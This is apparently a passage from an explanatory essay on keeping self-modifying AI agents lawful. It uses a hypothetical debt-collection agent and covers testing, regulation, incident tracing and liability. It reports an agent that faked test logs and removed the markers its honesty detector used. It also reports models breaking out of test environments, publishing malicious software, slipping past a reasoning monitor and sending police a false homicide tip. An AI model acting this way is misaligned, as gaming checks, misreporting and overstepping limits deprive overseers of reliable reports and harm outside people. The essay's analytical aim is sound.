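Every repair helped, but none restored the original level. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool and having another model review it before each reuse, though they did not test this. For downloaded tools, they tested a warning. When they hid malicious code in popular open-source projects, the best of six models rejected only 7.3% of the projects. When they told that model to assess each project's safety first, it rejected 69%.

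Most of these tests measure whether an agent refuses to do harm on request, which is only a proxy for obeying the law. An agent could refuse every malicious request and still break the law by phoning debtors at midnight. It could also become more willing to write attack code for a security firm without breaking any law. The collection agent's breaches would mostly come from harmless requests, as happened with the agents that chose copyrighted photographs without checking.

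The refund and medical-record cases are closer to that situation. If accumulated experience pushes an agent towards finishing its task, it will probably do the most damage to constraints that require the agent to stop or do nothing, such as a ban on calling after nine. None of these experiments measured that directly.

### An agent that blinded its own detector

In these experiments, the agents lost safeguards as a side effect. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that disabled a check on its own honesty. The system starts with one coding agent, which rewrites its own tools and workflow while the underlying model stays fixed. It tests each new version on programming tasks, archives the ones that work, and picks parents for further versions from that archive. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in one benchmark, up from 20%.

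The agent sometimes made false reports. It wrote a convincing log of software tests it had never run, then read the log and concluded that its changes had passed. The researchers tried to get the system to correct this itself by scoring versions on how well they avoided it. Their detector used special markers to distinguish real tool use from imitation. They hid the detector's code from the agent and told it not to remove the markers.

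Some versions reduced the false reports, but one got a perfect score by removing the markers the detector relied on. The researchers noticed because the archive recorded every change to the code. Sakana AI, which worked on the project with the University of British Columbia, concludes in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that this case was easy to detect but that preventing such cheating will take more work. Zhang and colleagues report that the cheating happened more often when the agent could see the detector's code. They found no evidence of malicious behaviour in the agents.

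This can happen without any intention to deceive, because selection keeps whatever scores well. If the collection agent could edit its own code, it might delete the line that logs calls made after 9 p.m., and its record would then show no late calls. Deleting that line would itself be a violation, because federal rules require collectors to keep records that show whether they complied.

In the experiment, the agent could not change how the archive worked or how the system chose parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that later systems, such as Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

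### How often does this happen without an attacker?

The strongest doubt about all this is about how often it happens. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (October 2026), Chen, Feng and colleagues surveyed 683 papers on the subject and related topics. They accept that experience from harmless tasks can make an agent less safe. But they argue that the evidence they discuss, much of which involves planted memories or poisoned lessons, does not show how common drift is when nobody is attacking the agent.

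In one benchmark in the survey, agents learned skills from a series of tasks, and researchers then tested them in fresh sessions. Attacks succeeded 41.3% of the time after nine malicious tasks, 35.3% after three, and 16.0% after none. So the malicious tasks did not cause all of the harm, but the 16.0% could come from learning from harmless tasks or from weaknesses the agents had from the start.

Chen and colleagues describe an experiment that could settle the question. Researchers would let an agent evolve on ordinary work, including its failures, refusals and corrections, with no malicious input. At intervals, they would test it on the same set of situations, under the same rules about what it may do, to see whether it had become more likely to act without confirmation, less careful with private data or less likely to refuse.

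They would also record every update the agent considered, including the rejected ones. If the collection agent stopped asking permission before recording calls, the record could show whether it had discarded its lessons from calls where the debtor said no, or had never had such a call. The company would have to change how the agent selects lessons in the first case, and what it practises on in the second. Finding no drift would also be useful, at least for the kinds of work tested.

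This doubt is fair, and it also applies to the misevolution experiments. They show that drift can happen and, for memory, give a good explanation of why, but they don't provide a rate that a company could use to predict its own agent's breaches.

### The impossibility result

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a group of AI agents cannot continuously improve itself, remain completely isolated and keep its safety unchanged all at the same time. If this is right, the safety of an isolated group that keeps improving itself will eventually drift, even without an attacker.

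In this argument, safe behaviour is an ideal probability distribution, π\*, over everything the agents could write. Their actual behaviour in round t is another distribution, P_t, and the further it is from π\*, the less safe they are. In each round, the agents generate N examples and retrain only on those. Because they are isolated, they get no further information about π\* from outside.

It follows that the agents' information about what is safe can never increase, because each version learns only from the one before. It can decrease when a safe but rare behaviour fails to appear in the examples. If the behaviour has probability p, the chance that all N examples miss it is

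(1 − p)^N ≤ e^(−Np).

If the agents train on 10,000 examples per round, a behaviour that makes up one in 10,000 of their outputs will be missing from about 37% of rounds, and one that makes up one in 100,000 from about 90%. The collection agent's habit of hanging up when a debtor mentions a lawyer could easily be that rare.

Wang and colleagues then assume that when the examples contain neither a behaviour nor anything similar, its expected probability shrinks by a fixed proportion each round, apart from a small remainder. If that proportion were 10%, a behaviour absent for 20 rounds would fall to about 12% of its original probability. The assumption is plausible, but models also generalise, so training on one kind of lawful conduct might preserve another.

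The paper's abstract calls the combination impossible, but its formal result is only that isolated systems "typically" become less safe if training reaches a stage where some safe behaviours have become very rare. The rule that information cannot increase also allows it to stay the same. The paper's experiment fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Over 20 rounds of self-training, agents built on a small model, Qwen3-8B, gave answers to attack prompts whose average harmfulness score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale.

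A simpler argument about obeying the law needs none of these assumptions. The theorem treats the standard of safe behaviour as fixed, but laws change, and an isolated agent has no way to find out. Few commercial agents are isolated, but contact with the world helps only if some of it carries information about the law. The collection agent talks to people all day, yet it cannot learn from a payment whether the call was lawful.

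Chen and colleagues treat the result as a design constraint rather than a law of nature, which seems right. A builder who wants an agent to keep changing has to give up isolation. Wang and colleagues suggest adding an outside checker, bringing in fresh data from the real world, regularly comparing the agent with its original version, and deleting old or unsafe memories.

### What to freeze and what to approve

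A builder can let the agent change a part freely, require approval for each change, or freeze the part. For the collection agent, a reasonable division might look like this:

| Part | Restriction | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rules, logs and the code that checks the agent | Only people can change them | Rules stay out of date until someone updates them |
| Facts about debtors | The agent may add them freely | Some will be wrong |
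| Lessons about how to collect | Approval before reuse | The agent learns more slowly |
| Tools | Approval for each new tool and each new kind of use | The agent repeats work while it waits |
| Workflow | Approval for each change | Improvements take longer to arrive |
| Model | Frozen between releases | The agent cannot build new skills into its weights |

To obey the law, the agent has to remember when a debtor works nights or has a lawyer, so freezing its whole memory would be a mistake. General lessons drawn from success, such as the note about lawsuits, are more dangerous. The agent could also store its refusals as lessons. Zhao and colleagues found that this made agents safer on a mix of harmless and harmful tasks, but also made them refuse some harmless requests.

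The case for a complete freeze is strongest for the rules, the logs and the checking code, because an agent that can edit these can hide its breaches. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar protection, a part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. Freezing the model is also sensible for most companies, because retraining is the deepest change and the attempted repair recovered little.

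Restrictions on learning can limit an agent's performance. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, when the researchers froze the agent that wrote the changes, the coding agents improved at first but the gains soon tapered off. Chen and colleagues describe a method that repairs or retires unsafe skills. It cut successful attacks in later sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed in those sessions fell from 53.3% to 40.7%.

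Requiring approval has similar drawbacks. Zhou and colleagues point out that waiting allows broader testing of an update but delays its benefits. In another experiment that the survey covers, a very strict system for authorising actions cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by 35 percentage points with one model and 44 with another. A looser permission, which covered up to three calls of a defined type, recovered some of the lost work, and no attacks succeeded.

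The company also has to decide how long an approval lasts. If it allowed last month's agent to offer settlements without review, it based that permission on how the agent behaved then. After the workflow changes, someone should decide whether the permission still applies. This will often be wasted effort for small changes, but a change that looks small, such as adding two more drafts to the workflow, can still affect how the agent behaves.

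## Checking each version and tracing a breach to its source

The company that runs the collection agent has a new version ready, perhaps compressed to run on cheaper machines or built from last week's best variant. Someone should check four things before releasing it, starting with the one that takes the least work.

The first check is whether the copy is exact. If the version is meant to be a clone, its checksum should match the approved file's. The second check is whether the copy has the right settings and location limits. It is safer to read these from the running program than from the file they should have come from. The tester can also have the copy try something forbidden, such as calling a test number in a state it isn't allowed to call, and confirm that the call doesn't go through.

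Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows why the second check matters. Anthropic admits that, before its models broke into outsiders' systems, it had relied mostly on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants its testing partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation. It also wants them to ask the model to try to escape under close supervision, telling it to stop and report if it succeeds, and to confirm that each exercise can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way around it. The collection company could test for this by giving its agent a debtor whom it may not lawfully call that day and seeing whether it waits.

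The tester next runs a fixed set of legal test cases, each with a situation and the acts the law allows. In one, a debtor says she works nights. In another, she mentions her lawyer halfway through the call, and in a third, other copies of the agent have already called her seven times that week. The tester has to examine everything the agent does in each case, because a polite and accurate final letter doesn't show whether the agent asked for permission before recording the call.

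*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a way to produce test cases in bulk. One AI model splits laws such as the EU's data protection regulation into single rules that a program can check. Other models build a simulated office around a rule, with databases and logs, and write a request that tempts the agent being tested to break it. The requests range from neutral ones to several paragraphs with a boss's order, an urgent deadline and a personal appeal. A program then audits the whole run and checks for steps the agent left out. The first step is the weak point, because a model that misreads the law will produce a test that rewards the same misreading. A lawyer should therefore check the rules, even if nobody has time to check every scenario.

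Finally, the company runs the same cases on the parent version and lists those that the parent passed and the new version failed, so that someone can read them one by one. This list is more informative than the overall rates. If the parent breaks the law in 2% of calls and the new version in 3%, the company needs about 3,800 calls with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What a clean result proves

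If an agent commits a breach in a share p of its acts, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

After 300 trials without a breach, the company can rule out, at 95% confidence, a breach rate above 0.99%. An agent that performs 10,000 acts a day could still be committing up to about 100 breaches a day.

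| Clean trials | Highest rate still possible | Breaches in 10,000 acts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1 |

The true rate may be zero. But thirty thousand trials are a lot of work to show only that one agent probably commits no more than one breach a day, and the company may run thousands of clones.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and test cases often aren't. If the 300 cases are ten situations with thirty wordings each, and the agent treats every wording of a situation alike, the company has effectively run only ten trials. A clean result is then consistent with a rate of up to 26%. A random sample of real calls avoids this problem but is likely to miss rare situations. If one debtor in 1,000 mentions a lawyer, 300 random calls have only about a one in four chance of including such a debtor. The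 company therefore needs a fixed set of cases for the rare situations that matter legally and a random sample to estimate the overall rate.

It also has to repeat each case, because a model can act differently when given the same task again. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs of UK AISI's hacking exercise. With only five runs, the testers would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

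Running more trials does not show how software will behave in a situation that nobody tested. In its September assessment of the earlier break-ins, Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that could not be solved within bounds and that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

### Checking an agent that keeps learning

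An agent that updates its own notes may need a check after every task. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested how well such checks work on agents that trade in a simulated market. In their benchmark, EvoPathBench, the underlying model and tools stay fixed while the agent revises its memories or written skills. Each agent goes through five learning episodes. Before the first episode and after each one, the researchers test a frozen copy of the agent on market episodes it can't learn from, to see which updates helped and which did damage.

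In one experiment, an agent proposed several new versions of its skill document, and an acceptance rule either saved one of them or kept the current version. The researchers compared an open rule with a safeguarded one, which required signs of improvement and rejected updates that made earlier results worse.

| | Open | Safeguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0.0% | 16.5% |
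| Accepted updates that helped on unseen episodes | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Agreement between the check and later performance | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The safeguards halved the harmful updates, mainly by accepting far fewer updates overall. The share saved fell by 61 percentage points, and the last row shows that the safeguards were no better at predicting later performance.

In another experiment, the agents traded for three episodes under one market pattern and then for two under a different one. Lin and colleagues found no method that reliably replaced the old rule with a new one. Some methods scored better than others, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Two episodes gave the agents little evidence to learn from, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would succeed with more.

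Average scores could also hide damage. After learning unrelated tasks, agents using a method called SkillOpt got worse at the original task in 20.8% of cases, compared with 23.6% for agents that learned nothing. When the SkillOpt agents did get worse, though, their scores fell almost twice as much.

These are trading results, and "harmful" means a lower trading score. Nobody counted breaches, although one of the six kinds of task had binding limits on short selling and position size, which resemble legal constraints. The trade-off in the table is probably better for a debt collector than for a trader, because a missed improvement costs the company some income, while a harmful update could lead to unlawful phone calls to thousands of people.

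It is harder to say whether a legal check would beat 56%. Checking whether a call came after 9 p.m. should be much more reliable than predicting a noisy market, but checking for harassment might not be. The failure to revise old rules seems likely to occur in law too, and may be worse there. A trading agent loses money when the market changes, which is a sign that its rules are out of date, but a collection agent's results look the same after a statute changes. The company therefore has to give the agent the new rule and test whether it still follows the old one.

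### How regulators approve software that changes

A regulator that approves a product's software faces the same problem on a larger scale, because the approved version may be out of use within months. Rules for cars, AI systems and medical devices handle this differently.

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates to vehicles. It applies in the EU, Japan and several other countries, but not in the United States. A manufacturer needs a certified process for managing updates, and before each update it must work out whether the change affects anything the vehicle's approval covers, such as braking or steering. If the change needs a new or extended approval, the manufacturer changes an identifier called the RXSWIN, which an inspector can read from the car. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions that correspond to each identifier, with data such as checksums for verifying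 them.

An investigator can therefore tell which approved software a car was running when it broke the law, which helps trace faults. The identifier doesn't show that the software obeys traffic law, and it depends on the manufacturer recognising which updates matter. An engineer at Waymo, for example, might not have connected a change in traffic prediction with school buses.

The EU's AI Act requires an assessment before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. High-risk uses include judging people's creditworthiness and sorting job applications. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented for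 the first assessment don't count as substantial.

None of these high-risk duties bind providers yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The collection agent would probably not count as high-risk unless it also assessed people's creditworthiness.

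American medical-device law has gone furthest in letting regulators approve changes ahead of time. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, and release the retrained version only if it misses no more strokes than before.

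The collection company could borrow this idea for its own agent, even though no regulator requires it. Its lawyers would approve a list of permitted changes, the test each change has to pass, and the events that require them to review the agent again. This works well for planned retraining but less well for an agent that changes itself, which people use partly because it finds changes nobody thought of.

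Small changes can also add up. If the plan lets each version score one percentage point lower than its parent on the legal tests, the tenth update could score ten points lower than the version the lawyers approved. The company should compare every version with the approved one as well as with its parent.

### Working back from a breach

When a breach occurs anyway, the company first has to save the evidence: the agent's exact version, brief, settings and memory, the legal rules it applied, and everything it received and did. Then the company can check where else the same breach occurs.

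| Where the breach occurs | Likely source | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| In every copy, since the first version | Brief or construction | Correct the brief and replay the case. If the breach recurs, have a lawyer examine the rule, or test the trained habit |
| Only in one country or state | Jurisdiction | Compare the agent's rule with the law in force there on that date |
| In some copies but not in others doing the same work | Copying | Compare their files, settings, permissions and logs with those of a lawful copy |
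| More often from version to version | Selection or self-change | Find the first version that does it and list what changed |

When a breach began matters as much as where it occurred. Waymo's school-bus fault arrived with an update, though its presence in every taxi made it look like an error in the original design. If every copy in one country starts breaking the law on the same day, the investigator should check for a new statute before looking at the code.

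Chance can mislead the investigator too. If every clone breaks the law in 1% of its calls and each has made 50 calls, about 60% of the clones will have clean records. The fault then seems to affect only some copies, and the company may waste weeks comparing identical files. Before concluding that two copies differ, the company should test the apparently clean one many times on the case in which the other broke the law.

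If an update caused the breach, the quickest way to find it is to test the version halfway back, then keep halving the range that remains. Six rounds are enough for 64 versions, provided the fault remained in every version after it appeared. If the breach occurs in only 21% of runs, as in the UK exercise, each round needs 13 runs for a 95% chance of detecting it in a faulty version. The method works only if the company has kept the old versions.

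Keeping earlier versions also makes repair easier. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model had apparently generalised from exercises whose instructions mentioned a reviewer. The company discarded three days of training, went back to a version saved before the habit appeared, and changed the exercises. A wrong diagnosis can make things worse, as when Knight Capital's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working.

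### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described the murder and included a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

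A person who did this could have broken Pennsylvania law, which makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowingly having no such information.

Jurisdiction is an unlikely source, since inventing a witness account for the police is wrong by almost any country's standards. Copying is also unlikely, because Haiku 4.5 is a model that Anthropic sells, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that this copy was damaged. The accounts also don't mention any change the model had made to itself. The remaining possible sources are the brief and construction.

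The brief barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but according to Anthropic's report it "did not rule out form submissions", which was an obvious gap. The model apparently didn't treat a false tip as destructive. The brief also sent the model to live websites, where an invented task could have real consequences.

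But the model's training, as well as its brief, had probably left something out. A person with the same instructions would not need a separate ban on lying to detectives. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions another case, in which a model submitted forms on a government website "instead of stopping before submission". This sounds as if the model was supposed to stop, in which case a better brief might not have been enough.

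The researchers could measure how much each cause contributed by replaying the task on a simulated copy of the page. They would run the original brief many times, then run it again with one added line forbidding the model to submit forms. If the line stopped the tips, adding it would be enough to fix this task. The model would probably still do something similar in the next task whose author forgot the line, so the company would also want to know how often a differently trained model submits the tip under the original brief.

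The delay in finding the tip was a separate failure. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) describes the place it was found as the company's own test logs. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, though the company's report gives 8 October. The police found the tip marked as spam and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

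Nearly all of the delay was in detection. In August, Anthropic had written that it monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. That may be why the tip went unnoticed, although the company has not said so. A reviewer who reads a random 5% of runs has a 5% chance of finding a breach that happens once, and the agent has to commit 45 breaches before the sample has a 90% chance of including at least one. Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how common a fault is, but when the fault is as serious as a false statement to the police, it would be better to block the form before it goes out.

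Anthropic has since built software that does this. In tests, it stopped every case in the company's report, but Anthropic built it in response to those cases, so the result is weak evidence that it would stop new ones. The company has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that the monitoring works. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal, and a spam filter helped limit it in Philadelphia.

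### Mistake or disregard

The company also needs to know whether the agent made a mistake or knew its action was wrong. This affects the repair, and some breaches, including the Pennsylvania offence, depend on what the person knew.

An investigator can begin with the information the agent had. Haiku 4.5 had never been on that street, and the page contained no description to match. It therefore had enough information to recognise the statement as false, but this doesn't show that it considered whether the statement was true. Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but says its view may change.

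The agent's own account is weak evidence. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the malicious software it had published, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Its reasoning at the time is slightly better evidence. Several times, on meeting signs of the real internet, it noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, which suggests it gave little weight to which was true. But the same reasoning could also mislead other software. Anthropic checked the transcript with a monitor designed to read models' reasoning, and the monitor accepted that everything was simulated and missed the incident.

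Replaying a run with one fact changed gives better evidence. For the Philadelphia tip, the researchers could add a sentence saying that detectives read every submission and that a false one could divert a murder inquiry. If Haiku 4.5 then stopped in nearly every run, the original act was probably a mistake. If it acknowledged the sentence and submitted the tip anyway, the act would be closer to knowing disregard. Mythos 5 behaved this way when it kept attacking a software project after reading that the maintainer was a real person.

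Carelessness lies between the two, as with the Copyright-Bench agents that never opened the copyright notice. Requiring a careless agent to check before it acts may be enough. If an agent recognises the harm and goes ahead anyway, the company has to block the act from outside the model or stop using that model for the job.

### Who has to answer for the breach

The first candidate is the deployer, the person or company that put the software into use. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$812. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, since the airline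 had chosen to put the chatbot on its website.

For the collection agent, the source of the fault can decide the case. Under the American debt-collection act, a collector can escape liability for an unintentional violation that resulted from a genuine error, provided it had procedures reasonably designed to avoid such errors. In *Jerman v. Carlisle* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that this defence doesn't cover a collector who misreads the act. A company whose developers misunderstood the act therefore can't use the defence, however careful they were. The company has a much better chance if a copy lost a setting despite sensible checks, and its release records then become its main evidence.

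Deployers may also find it harder to claim that they couldn't have foreseen a breach. Blycha and colleagues argue that an agent's unpredictability is no excuse, because published incidents have made this kind of harm foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted the particular act. *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn't disappear*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an adviser at a security company, similarly argues that the word "misconfiguration", though it sounds like bad luck, could help to prove negligence if the agent had more access than its job required.

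The maker can also be liable, sometimes together with the user. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot had taken his eyes off the road to look for his phone. The jury held the driver responsible for the other 67% and awarded about $243 million against Tesla, mostly as punishment. Companies that supply software to other businesses can be sued too. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against a company whose software screens candidates, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether anyone had discriminated.

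The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make claims against makers easier. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. The injured person has to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not carelessness. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. A maker remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Another company that substantially modifies the product outside the maker's control is treated as a manufacturer, so a debt collector that retrains a model it bought could take on a maker's liabilities.

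The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Injury includes psychological harm that a doctor recognises, so a debtor who became ill after months of midnight calls might have a claim. A debtor who merely paid money she didn't owe would have to rely on other law.

It is less clear how far makers are responsible for what their models do during testing. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. No court has ruled on this yet.

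All of these claims need a defendant. The closest courts have come to ruling on software with no owner is a case about Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes cryptocurrency deposits to hide where the money came from. Its developers had given up the power to change or stop some of the programs. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2022, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), an appeals court held that the sanctions law didn't apply to the unchangeable programs, because the law covers only property and nobody could own those programs.

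Prosecutors had more success against a person, Roman Storm, one of the founders of Tornado Cash. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Storm's identity was known, and he was in the United States. The maker of a self-copying agent might be anonymous, or might have released the first version years earlier, and the descendant that caused the harm might contain little of the original code.

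The authorities may still be able to stop such an agent. It has to rent servers and spend money, so a hosting company can delete a copy and a cryptocurrency exchange can freeze its account. But these companies will usually owe the victim nothing if they didn't know what their customer was doing. For injuries that the new EU directive covers, member states may set up compensation schemes for victims who can't find anyone liable. Many countries already compensate victims of hit-and-run drivers this way, with money from other drivers' insurers.
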